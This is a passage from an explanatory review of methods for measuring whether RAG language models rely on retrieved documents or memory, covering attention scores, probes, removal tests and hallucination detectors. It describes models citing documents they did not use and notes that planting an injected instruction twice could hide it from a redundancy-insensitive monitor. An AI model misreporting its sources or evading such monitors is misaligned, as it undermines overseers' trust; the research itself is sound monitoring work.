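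ALTI+ also stops before the last step, in which the model converts its final vector into word probabilities, so it can't distinguish the reasons for choosing one word from those for choosing another.

### Average attention and gradients

In a RAG system, the model reads the documents, the question and the answer so far as one text. The simplest internal score for a sentence is the attention its tokens get while the model writes the answer, averaged over all attention heads. Another is the gradient, the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to the numbers that represent a token. A common version sums the absolute values of these slopes, so it measures how sensitive the answer is to a token but not in which direction.

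Computing gradients requires a backward pass. Gradients also describe the effect of very small changes, while removing a sentence is a large change. When an answer has probability 0.999, small changes to a document may hardly affect that probability, even if deleting the document would change the answer completely.

Averaging attention over all heads takes less compute but is less reliable. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it again in 2025, it did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, as it had for the older Phi-3-mini. In one of their examples, based on a report of an American football game, the model stated that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards and listed the distances of all three of his field goals. One head attended closely to those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. When averaged over all heads, attention was highest on an apparently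 arbitrary token.

Most attention heads seem to be little use for measuring reliance. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) scored the 672 heads of Llama-3.2-3B by their attention to the relevant part of the context. Only two scored above 0.2, and only 113 above 0.05. Many heads also put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

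That explains why averages can fail, but not why they work for some models. The difference may depend on how the useful heads are distributed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimated how useful each head was and found that the useful ones were mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B. Weighting all heads equally may be a tolerable approximation for Llama-3.1-8B but not for Phi-3.5-mini.

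Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used AttnLRP to identify attention heads that draw on the context and heads that draw on the prior. They measured each head's relevance when a model took a false answer from an altered passage, and again when it recalled the right answer without a passage. They called the 100 heads whose relevance was higher by the largest margin with the passage "in-context heads", and the 100 whose relevance was higher by the largest margin without it "parametric heads".

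In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the top 20 heads of either kind reduced performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, while disabling random heads barely affected it. Disabling 20 in-context heads reduced performance about as much as disabling 100 heads selected by an attention-based method. This is fairly good evidence that ranking heads by relevance identifies ones that affect the answer.

The separation is not complete, though. Disabling in-context heads also impaired answers from memory, probably because some of these heads process the question. So a head being active when the model reads a document does not necessarily mean the model is using the document.

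### How AT2 learns which heads to use

AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, is the method mentioned earlier that fits one formula for each model. It works as follows:

1. Collect example prompts that include a context, and have the model answer them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000.
2. For each example, hide each token of the context with probability one half, and compute the probability of the original answer. Repeat this 32 times with different random choices.
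3. Using the full context, record how much attention each context token gets from each head while the model writes the answer.
4. Give each head h a coefficient θₕ, and score each part s of the context by a weighted sum of its attention aₕ(s):

   score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(s)

5. For each ablation, add up the scores of the tokens that remained. Adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the logits of the measured probabilities.

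After training, the coefficients stay fixed. For a new answer, AT2 needs only the attention weights and the formula in step 4. The sums in step 5 are the same kind of prediction that the linear datamodeling score evaluates, so training optimizes fairly directly for that score.

This score can rank sentences differently from an average. Suppose a model has two heads. The first gives 0.6 of its attention to the sentence about refunds and 0.1 to the one about baggage, and the second gives 0.1 and 0.7. The baggage sentence has the higher average, 0.40 against 0.35. If the ablations show that the second head's attention is only weakly related to the answers, its coefficient might be 0.05 and the first head's 1. The refund sentence then scores 0.605 and the baggage sentence 0.135.

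Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets of questions and news summaries. They measured its performance by the linear datamodeling score and by the fall in log-probability after removing the top five parts. AT2 matched methods that fit a new formula for each answer and consistently beat gradients and average attention. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the tested task, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

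Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring an answer afterwards takes less than half the time of one pass. Fitting a separate formula for each answer takes at least 32 passes, so AT2 should take less total time after about 2,000 answers.

In another test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. On HotpotQA, where most passages are distractions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages with 32 ablations per question did. This suggests the scores are useful beyond tests that resemble AT2's training.

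The limits come mostly from attention. If a model gives "cat" probability 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the attention weights don't show which evidence led to the word it generated. In the airline example, both the 45-day and the 90-day sentences might get high scores, although a removal test would give them opposite signs. AT2 also ignores interactions between parts of the context.

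A further difficulty for monitoring is that AT2's training does not ensure that answers taken from a document get higher scores overall than answers recalled from memory, as a low-reliance alarm requires. Step 5 maximises a correlation within each example, and that correlation does not change if all the example's scores double. AT2 therefore learns to rank the parts of one context.

### Probes for the source of an answer

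A probe makes that comparison directly. Researchers collect answers whose source they know, save the model's activations for each, and train a small classifier to predict the source from the activations. The training answers are labeled by source rather than by correctness, unlike the data for detectors trained on marked hallucinations.

The hard part is knowing whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models false statements that conflicted with their memory, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and then asked for the same fact. They labelled the answer as coming from the context if the model repeated the false statement, and from memory if it gave its original answer. They discarded all other answers.

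Linear probes were trained on some kinds of fact and tested on others. The best probe used a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B and reached 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. As a check, probes were also trained on the first token of the text, which the model processes before the false statement becomes apparent. As expected, these did no better than guessing.

Boer and colleagues point out a weakness in these labels. Both sources are available in every prompt, so the probe might learn how a model resolves a conflict rather than where it gets an answer when there is no conflict. With their dataset, AttriWiki, they try to leave the model only one source.

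### How AttriWiki separates memory from reading

Boer and colleagues began with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and used GPT-4o-mini to choose up to three names from each passage, such as people or places. They then tested whether the model under study could supply each name without the full passage in three ways: with a dialogue in which one speaker can't remember the name, with a direct question, and with the passage cut off just before the name. If the model succeeded in any of the three, they counted the name as known.

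For a known name, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the passage to leave out the name and added an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", so the model under study had to recall the name. For an unknown name, GPT-4o-mini removed a different name, so that both kinds of passage were edited similarly, and the model had to read the unknown name from the passage. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

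The probes used activations from either the first token the model generated or the last token of the name. The simplest probe used only the final layer. The other two learned a weighted combination of all layers; one passed it to a linear classifier and the other to a small neural network. Boer and colleagues report macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1.0. It balances missed cases against false alarms for each source, then averages the two scores.

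| Probe | First generated token | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only, linear | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| All layers, linear | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| All layers, neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

The ranges cover the three models. Activations for memory and context overlapped in the early layers and separated from the middle onwards. For the first generated token, the linear probe gave the most weight to layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen. Probing the last token of the name gives slightly better results, but the first token is more useful for a monitor because its signal is available before the model has written the answer.

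The high scores partly reflect differences in the text. Known names tend to be more famous, and classifiers given only the words of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68. For instance, Boer and colleagues noticed that "countries" and "nationalities" were more common in the memory examples. This bias is too weak to explain a score of 0.96, but the probe may have learned some of it.

### What the probe responds to

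Boer and colleagues then applied the linear probe to other datasets without retraining it. They used the activations at the first generated token.

| Test | Passage in the prompt | Intended source | Labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Contains the answer, which the model did not know | Context | 94–99.7% |
| WebQuestions | None | Memory | 97–99.9% |
| Irrelevant passage | Unrelated to a question the model could answer | Memory | 92% |
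| Decoy | Unrelated, but contains the answer's exact words | Memory | 72% (Llama only) |

The first two results could come from a classifier that only detects whether a prompt has a passage. Every SQuAD prompt has one and no WebQuestions prompt does, so such a classifier would score 100% on both tests. The irrelevant-passage test rules out this explanation, because the same classifier would get every case in it wrong.

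A more serious weakness is that the probes seem to rely partly on whether the answer's words appear in the prompt. On the decoy test, accuracy fell to 72% for the linear probe and to 54% for the neural network, which is little better than guessing. But some of the apparent mistakes may be correct, since the answer's words could have helped the model produce the answer even when they appeared in an unrelated passage. The test provides no independent way to check this.

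This matters for retrieval because documents often mention the right name without supporting the claim. For example, a user might ask who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the retrieved passage might mention Mary Shelley only in a list of people born in London. The neural network did slightly better on AttriWiki itself, but its larger drop suggests that a more flexible probe is not necessarily better.

When both the context and the model's memory could supply the answer, the linear probe attributed 87% of answers to the context. Boer and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe doesn't merely detect whether the model knows a fact. There is no correct label for these answers, but Qwen2.5-7B followed the passage at about the same rate in Abbas and colleagues' edited-passage test.

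### Using the wrong source

Boer and colleagues also used the probe to test whether errors were related to where the model got its answer. The model could answer some of the questions from memory, and these came with an irrelevant passage. It could answer the others only from the passage provided. This test produced the increases in error mentioned earlier, up to about 70% when the model wrongly used the passage and about 30% when it wrongly used memory.

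These are relative increases, so if 20% of answers from the right source were wrong, the corresponding figures for the wrong source would be 34% and 26%. Many answers were wrong even when the probe indicated the right source, so the right source is not a reliable sign of a correct answer. The analysis relied on the probe to identify sources, so part of the link between wrong sources and wrong answers could come from wrong answers having unusual activations, regardless of where the model got them.

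Kahardipraja and colleagues built a probe from the outputs of attention heads that copy text from the context. It distinguishes answers drawn from the context from those drawn from memory, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 in three models. The attention of the same heads also identifies the copied token correctly in 84% to 97% of cases. AttnLRP does so in 96% to 99% of cases but needs a backward pass. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained the probe on altered passages, so it may have the weakness that Boer and colleagues see in labels derived from conflicts.

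All these probes assign each answer to one of two sources, although many answers use both. Each model needs its own probe, and retraining the model may mean regenerating the probe's training data, because the facts stored in the model will have changed. AttriWiki covers only Wikipedia text, and Boer and colleagues say their method works poorly on answers that contain no clear name.

They also excluded numbers and most dates when choosing names, so their results don't show whether the probe could find the source of a figure such as the 90 days in the Air Canada case.

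## Do the scores show what the model used?

Removing a sentence from the document shows whether the answer depends on it when everything else stays the same. But a model can use a sentence and still give the same answer without it, if the same information appears elsewhere in the document or the model learned it in training. Removal-based scores are then low, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignored its evidence.

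### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose the airline's policy page gives the refund deadline twice, once in the main text and once in a summary box. The following probabilities of the answer "45 days" are invented.

| Sentences present | Probability of "45 days" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Main text only | 0.88 |
| Summary box only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing either sentence alone lowers the log-probability by log(0.90/0.88), or 0.02 nats, while removing both lowers it by log(0.90/0.05), or 2.9 nats. The two leave-one-out scores add up to less than 2% of the joint effect, so someone who saw only those scores would think the deadline sentences hardly mattered.

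ContextCite does better here because its random ablations sometimes remove both sentences. Fitting its formula to these four cases, without the penalty on large weights, gives each sentence a weight of 2.6, which correctly marks both as important. But the formula then predicts that removing one sentence lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.69, when the actual drop is from 0.90 to 0.88. More copies make the problem worse. If five sentences state the deadline, only one random ablation in 32 removes them all on average, and more than a third of 32-ablation runs never remove all five.

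*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) compares masking one copy of a fact with masking every copy in long documents that contain text and charts. In a sample of 81 inputs, 40–55% of the correct answers survived masking one copy but not masking every copy, so a test that masked only one would have missed their dependence on the fact. The rate for documents in general may be lower, since only 30 of 145 questions in another sample had a second copy of the relevant fact.

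The same work shows that benchmarks can hide the problem. One benchmark builds its test cases by masking one element of a page at a time and discarding ambiguous results. This procedure kept 68% of the questions without a second copy but only 37% of those with one. Methods that remove one part at a time may therefore look better on such a benchmark than on ordinary documents.

### Scoring only unique influence

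Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, respond to repetition by giving credit only for information that the rest of the context does not contain. Their method, RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), divides a prompt into parts such as instructions, the question and retrieved passages. It scores each part Cᵢ by its conditional mutual information with the output T:

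Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other parts)

RISE(Cᵢ) = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

Δᵢ is the average amount part i adds to a prediction of the output when the rest of the context is known. Dividing each Δᵢ by the total makes the scores add up to 1.

Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the aim with someone looking for a café. Person A says to turn left, person B repeats the advice and person C says to take the second right. The listener turns left. They think a good explanation gives A most of the credit, B almost none because B added nothing new, and C none because C's advice doesn't help explain the left turn.

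The formula does not produce this result. It treats A and B identically, and under one of the paper's corollaries, exact duplicates each score zero. If C also scores zero, none of the three gets credit for the left turn.

To credit A and not B, the method would have to add them one at a time, in that order. In the airline example, adding the main-text sentence first raises the log-probability by log(0.88/0.05), or 2.87 nats, and adding the summary box then raises it by 0.02. If the summary box is added first, it gets the 2.87 nats and the main-text sentence gets the 0.02. Shapley values, which some attribution methods approximate, average over the possible orders and would give each sentence 1.4 nats. Sengupta and colleagues also describe scoring a group of parts together, which would give the pair 2.9 nats, but someone first has to work out which parts belong together.

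Dividing each score by the total can make the scores more misleading. Suppose the page has a third sentence, and removing it lowers the log-probability by 0.05 nats. If we divide the three leave-one-out scores by their total, the third sentence gets 53% of the credit and the two deadline sentences share the rest, although the answer depends almost entirely on the deadline.

Sengupta and colleagues point out that rewarding repetition could make an attacker's instruction look well supported if it were planted in several retrieved documents. Ignoring repetition avoids this problem, but it is a weakness in a monitor that looks for influential text, because an attacker who plants the instruction twice could reduce the score of each copy to almost nothing.

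The experiments give little reason to prefer RISE to simple removal (leave-one-out). In tests on 30 prompts with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the two methods had identical results on both reported measures. In another test, with repeated and paraphrased text, RISE's rankings were less stable than removal's (a rank correlation of 0.31 versus 0.81). Sengupta and colleagues consider this an intended result of moving credit away from copies.

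### A password in a long text

Another way to test attribution faithfulness is to build a prompt in which only a known part can matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long unrelated text and asked the model for the password. The password was invented, so the model could not have known it from training. They first checked that the model answered correctly, then applied seven saliency methods, which score each input token for its influence on the answer.

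Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that goes to the system instructions, the password sentence and the question. The rest of the input is irrelevant by design, so a perfect method would score 100%. The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient size | 10.2% | 1.2% |
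| TokenSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan (suppressing attention to tokens) | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO (Zhang and colleagues' own method) | 45.3% | 15.4% |

The best of the older methods assigned about 80% of its score to irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens and about 94% at 10,000 tokens. Results were similar for two other models. Much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

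The decline is less severe than it looks, because a longer text has more irrelevant tokens and their small scores add up. The number of relevant tokens was about 72 at both lengths. AT2 scored the average relevant token about three times as high as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and about eight times as high at 10,000, so by this measure it separated them better in the longer text.

A second experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about what remained. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 81% with AT2 scores and 46% with uniform scores, so AT2 was quite good at identifying text the model didn't need. With 95% deleted, accuracy with AT2 scores fell to 36%.

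Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) adds an adjustable number to the attention each token receives. It searches for the numbers that make the answer most likely, with a penalty for raising attention to many tokens at once. The penalty favours concentrated scores, which the hit ratio rewards, so the comparison somewhat favours ABO. But ABO also did better in the deletion test, with 51% accuracy at 95% deletion.

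A passage's share of the score depends on how much other text surrounds it. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever less than 10% of an answer's score fell on the policy page would therefore behave very differently in short and long conversations.

### Prompts with pieces missing

Removing text may also leave a prompt unlike anything the model normally reads, which researchers call out of distribution. If the instructions refer to "the passage below" and there is no passage, the answer may become less likely because the prompt is odd, not because the model has lost information. In an extreme case from Sengupta and colleagues, a removal method assigned 92% of the credit to the question and 8% to the retrieved passages. Almost any answer becomes unlikely without its question, so the scores were little help in assessing the evidence.

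A common fix is to replace the missing text with something neutral, such as a blank token. But *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) notes that the placeholder may also make the input unusual. One alternative is to sample many replacements and average the results, which requires running the model more times.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes changing the model instead. It trains classifiers on inputs with pieces missing, so that such inputs are no longer out of distribution. Removing text then reduced accuracy much less than it did without this training, whichever removal method was used. But a company that uses someone else's model can't retrain it this way, and retraining could change how the model uses its context.

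A second model can also rewrite the selected words so that the text stays fluent. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares this with erasing words, replacing them with meaningless tokens and blocking attention to them. For models with general instruction training, only the rewritten texts remained similar to normal input. How the words were removed or replaced also affected which attribution methods appeared most faithful, so a ranking based on one technique may not hold for another.

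The objection is probably strongest when single words are removed. A document with one sentence missing usually still reads like a document, and a question without a document is an ordinary prompt, as long as the instructions no longer mention a document.

Replacing a fact with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates and other figures, leaves the text almost unchanged. It also works when a fact is repeated, because the researchers can edit every copy. But missing a copy can seriously distort the results. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. For between 31% and 95% of the answers first traced to memory, the original figure was still visible in a title or in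 the question. Correcting the mistake roughly halved the measured rates.

A capable model may also notice that a fact is false. Qwen2.5-14B gave the edited figure, stated the one it remembered and objected to the source in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. The 7B model did so once. False facts therefore produce a strange input of another kind, and this may become a larger problem with stronger models. (Facts about invented people or places avoid the conflict with memory.)

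Even a perfect edit makes the document conflict with the model's memory, whereas in ordinary retrieval the two usually agree. Boer and colleagues noted the same weakness in labels based on conflicts. A model might also rely on the original passage but not on an edited version, because the false figure looks implausible.

### Memory as another copy

The model's memory can have the same effect as the summary box in the airline example. If the page states the deadline once and the model also learned it in training, removing the page might lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88. The score would be the same whether the model had read the deadline from the page or ignored the page.

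When a page contains two copies of a fact, a researcher can find the model's dependence on it by removing both. Removing a single fact from the weights is harder, so the researcher can't check the 0.05 in the bottom row of the table this way.

Trinh and colleagues tested how memory affects attribution scores by training models further on cybersecurity texts and comparing the scores before and after. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all measure changes in the answer's probability, tended to give lower scores after the training. The scores from TokenShapley, which uses internal states, changed only slightly. The ranking of the most important passages also shifted, with agreement between the original and retrained models of 0.34 to 0.56 across the four methods, where 1 means identical rankings. Further training can change a model in other ways, so added memory may not explain the whole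 shift.

Trinh and colleagues treat the lower scores as a failure because the passages still support the answer. But the scores may accurately measure how much the answer depends on having the passage available, which does decrease after a model has learned the fact. A low score isn't evidence that the model didn't use the passage.

They also tried to use the scores to tell the two sources apart. For 1,987 questions, they combined three passages from the training collection with three from texts that the model had not seen in that training. Each method had to label whether the knowledge in a passage came from the weights or the context. None did better than 52%, when guessing would give 50%. The test is somewhat unfair because its labels record where the knowledge was available, not where the model got it, and a model can still read a passage in the context that it has seen before.

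The edited-passage experiments come closer to measuring what the model used, and removing text did poorly there too. Leave-one-out scores identified answers that came from memory with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, which Abbas and colleagues ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. The comparison at the disputed figure did better, averaging 0.79, but it requires knowing which figure to check. When Abbas and colleagues instead scored every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

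Abbas and colleagues also found that the better signal mainly detects whether the model can produce a claim without the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.81 on claims it could not produce without them and 0.65 on claims it could. The second group included 29 of the 35 answers from memory, which are the cases a monitor would most need to catch. Measurements taken only with the passages present were no better than guessing for five of the six models. These tests measured output probabilities and did not examine the model's internal states.

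### The attribution blind spot

Yu and colleagues looked for the missing information inside the model. They call the case in which memory and document lead to the same text the "attribution blind spot". Their method is called Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), after the psychological term for how people distinguish things they perceived from things they imagined. It works as follows:

1. Run the model with the document and again without it.
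2. At each selected layer, record the hidden state (the layer's activations) at the last token in both runs, and subtract one from the other.
3. Use 100 examples to find the direction in which these differences vary most at each layer.
4. Measure how far each difference extends in that direction:

   shift = (h_with − h_without) · v

Here h is the hidden state and v is the direction. If the difference is (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the shift is 2.6. A simple classifier takes the shifts from all selected layers, along with two kinds of measurement of how the outputs differ, and predicts whether the document was in the model's training data.

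The main tests used nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and 250 short Wikipedia passages from the WikiMIA dataset. CRM's AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and averaged 0.84. Standard methods that use only the probability the model assigns to a text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Removing the output measurements from CRM changed its average by less than 0.01, so nearly all the signal came from the hidden states.

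Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. Shuffling the labels reduced the AUROC to about 0.50, as expected. Matching seen and unseen passages by topic changed the AUROC by at most 0.06 in the three models tested. The method also worked when the models summarised passages or answered questions about them, and on a set of book extracts, where the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.97.

It is less clear that the method works because of the comparison with and without the document. A classifier that used only the final hidden state for the document averaged 0.76 and did better than CRM on both Llama models. Some of the signal may therefore come from how the model represents a familiar text, regardless of how that text affects the answer.

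The dates of the Wikipedia passages are a more serious concern. The experiment treats text from before March 2017 as seen in training and text from after February 2018 as unseen. But all nine models came out in 2024, and their training data probably included many Wikipedia pages from after 2018. The classifier may partly be distinguishing older text from newer text, and matching the passages by topic would not rule this out.

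The method failed on another benchmark, MIMIR, where its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.55 for three models, about the same as guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's seen and unseen texts coming from different collections, and conclude that CRM needs the two groups to be similar. This explanation is not very convincing, because texts from different collections should normally be easier to separate. The failure would make more sense if the method had relied on differences between seen and unseen texts in the other datasets, and MIMIR lacked those differences.

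Even if the method works as intended, knowing that a model saw a document in training doesn't show where its answer came from. The model may still read the answer from that document, and a new document may lead it to produce something similar that it learned elsewhere. Yu and colleagues say that CRM finds differences between groups of documents but cannot establish which source the model used for any single output. Finding no difference also doesn't show that the model is using its context reliably. They recommend experiments that force a model to use one source or the other, which would provide correct labels for individual answers. The AttriWiki probes attempt this, but they handle only names.

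### Citations for answers the model already had

A citation is the model's own account of where an answer came from, and post-rationalization gives it the same weakness. A citation is faithful only if the cited document both supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2025) looks for signs of post-rationalization in a model's citations.

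The researchers could not observe the causal effect directly, so they tested one of its implications, that adding an irrelevant document should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. They used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval, on questions from real users. One user asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and the model answered "Carl Weathers" with citations to two documents. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and ran the model again. This time it also cited the Nixon passage.

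They planted phrases in three types of document, and counted only the cases in which the model repeated its original statement.

| Document with the planted phrase | Statement repeated | Planted document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant to the question but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

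The claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful is based on documents that the researchers altered to attract a citation, so 57% is not the rate for the model's ordinary citations. The result for unrelated documents is easier to interpret, because the Nixon passage could not reasonably look like evidence for the answer, whereas a passage about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" could.

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the planted documents contained enough information to answer the question. The model produced the original statement in 14–21% of cases when given only the planted document, and in only 30–43% when given the documents it had originally cited. The researchers had expected a much larger gap. The results suggest that most planted documents did not contain the claim, but also that the model's answers were quite unstable.

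The experiment is good evidence that matching words can be enough to produce a citation, but it doesn't establish that the answers came from memory. The model could have read "Carl Weathers" in one of the two original documents and then added a citation to the Nixon passage because the name appeared there too. In that case, the original citations would be faithful and only the added one would be unfaithful.

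*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a later study of how an 8-billion-parameter model produces citations, fits this possibility. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, it found that simple cues drive the choice of citation, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. If so, even a correct citation may reveal little about the source of the answer.

Training does not necessarily correct this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) discusses three search agents, all based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose developers rewarded them for final answers that matched a reference. An agent gets the same reward whether it cites the document it used or another one that contains the same words. None of the papers that introduced these agents reported how many citations were faithful.

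## Does low reliance catch answers that depart from the evidence?

Reliance scores can find unfaithful outputs, which most of this research calls hallucinations, but their success varies widely. The AUROCs of the detectors described below range from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.99. Even when a detector works, it is often unclear whether it is detecting low reliance or something else that unfaithful answers have in common, such as length.

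### Hallucinated translations

Voita and colleagues' experiment with unrelated prefixes suggested that a low share for the source sentence might identify hallucinated translations. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on hallucinations that a model had produced itself.

Researchers added misspellings, capital letters or an extra word at the start to 50,000 English sentences, and kept the 2,200 cases where the change turned a reasonable Chinese translation into an almost entirely different one. In one case, a misspelled sentence about an American political group was translated as a notice about administrators' right to delete comments.

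Measured by relevance propagation, the source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations, so an alarm for low source reliance would have missed the hallucinations. When it hallucinated, the model kept drawing on the same few source words, whereas in a normal translation it draws on different ones as it moves through the sentence.

Xu and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the source words' contributions at successive steps. If three source words contribute 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to one translated word, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to the next, the similarity is 0.39. If the contributions stay the same, the similarity is 1.

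They then trained a very small classifier on the altered sentences and tested it on translations of unaltered text, which bilingual annotators had labelled. There were 189 hallucinations among 423 German–English translations and 111 among 408 English–Chinese ones. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Source contributions | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Source contributions, without the similarity between steps | 0.77 | 0.80 |
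| Same measurements, taken from average attention | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| LASER (compares the meaning of source and translation) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| XLM-R (language model trained on artificial errors) | 0.46 | 0.93 |

This is good evidence that source contributions can reveal hallucinations, but only extreme ones. The annotators looked for translations with large parts unrelated to the source, and counted those with only a few unfaithful phrases as non-hallucinations. The results therefore provide little evidence about smaller errors, such as the wrong number of days in a refund policy.

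### Lookback Lens and ReDeEP

Two methods from 2024 brought similar ideas to language models that answer from documents or summarise them. Lookback Lens, by Chuang and colleagues, compares how much attention each head gives to the context and to the answer so far:

lookback ratio = A(context) / [ A(context) + A(answer so far) ]

Here A is the average attention per token. If a head's attention averages 0.004 per context token and 0.012 per answer token, its ratio is 0.25. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples which heads' ratios indicate hallucinations.

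ReDeEP, by Sun and colleagues, has separate scores for external context and parametric knowledge. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, set out a version that works on whole sentences. For each attention head, it finds the context sentence c* that gets the most attention while the model writes the answer sentence r, and compares the meanings of the two:

external context score = cos( e(r), e(c*) )

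The function e converts a sentence to a vector that represents its meaning. The second score concerns the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which researchers often associate with stored facts. A technique called the logit lens converts the model's activations into word probabilities before and after each of these layers, and the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, averaged over the sentence's tokens:

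parametric knowledge score = average of JSD( p_before, p_after )

ReDeEP treats an answer as suspicious when its parametric score is high and its context score is low. Tan and colleagues found this pattern when Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered questions about companies' financial reports. Unfaithful sentences had lower context scores, and higher parametric scores in the later layers.

The context score measures similarity, though, not support. "Customers have 90 days to request a refund" is very similar to "Customers have 45 days to request a refund", so a misread number could easily get a high score. A feed-forward layer can also change the word probabilities for reasons other than recalling a fact.

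### LUMINA and random documents

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object that ReDeEP needs someone to select the right heads and layers for each model and dataset. Their context score compares the model's predictions with the retrieved documents (P) and with random ones (Q), while the question and answer stay the same:

context score = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u,v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u,v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u,v)

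The sums run over pairs of words u and v, and k is their similarity, ½(1 + cos(u, v)). With this k, the score is half the squared distance between the average word vectors under the two sets of predictions, where every word's vector is scaled to length 1 before averaging.

Suppose the policy page makes the model certain of "45" and a random document makes it certain of an unrelated word whose vector is at right angles to the vector for "45". The score is 1. If the random document makes it certain of "90" instead, and the vectors for the two numbers have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score is only 0.2. A change from one number to another may therefore produce a low score, even though it may be the change that matters most.

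The memory score measures how late in the network the model settles on its preferred word:

memory score = Σ l · (1 − min(pₗ / p_final, 1)) / Σ (l / Hₗ)

Here pₗ is the word's probability at layer l according to the logit lens, and Hₗ is the entropy of that layer's predictions. If the final probability is 0.8 and three earlier layers give 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the numerator is 1 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 1.75. If all three earlier layers give the word zero probability, the numerator is 6. Yeh and colleagues interpret a probability that settles late as a sign that the model is adding knowledge from its weights. They subtract the context score from the memory score, with equal weights, and average the result over the answer.

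They tested whether the scores behave as measures of reliance should, which ReDeEP did not. As expected, the context score was higher with documents than without, and the memory score was lower. But each test used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even a small average difference statistically significant, so the tests don't show that the scores are accurate for a single answer.

The main experiments used RAGTruth and HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The table includes an entropy baseline, which measures only how uncertain the model is. All figures are AUROCs.

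| Dataset and model | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
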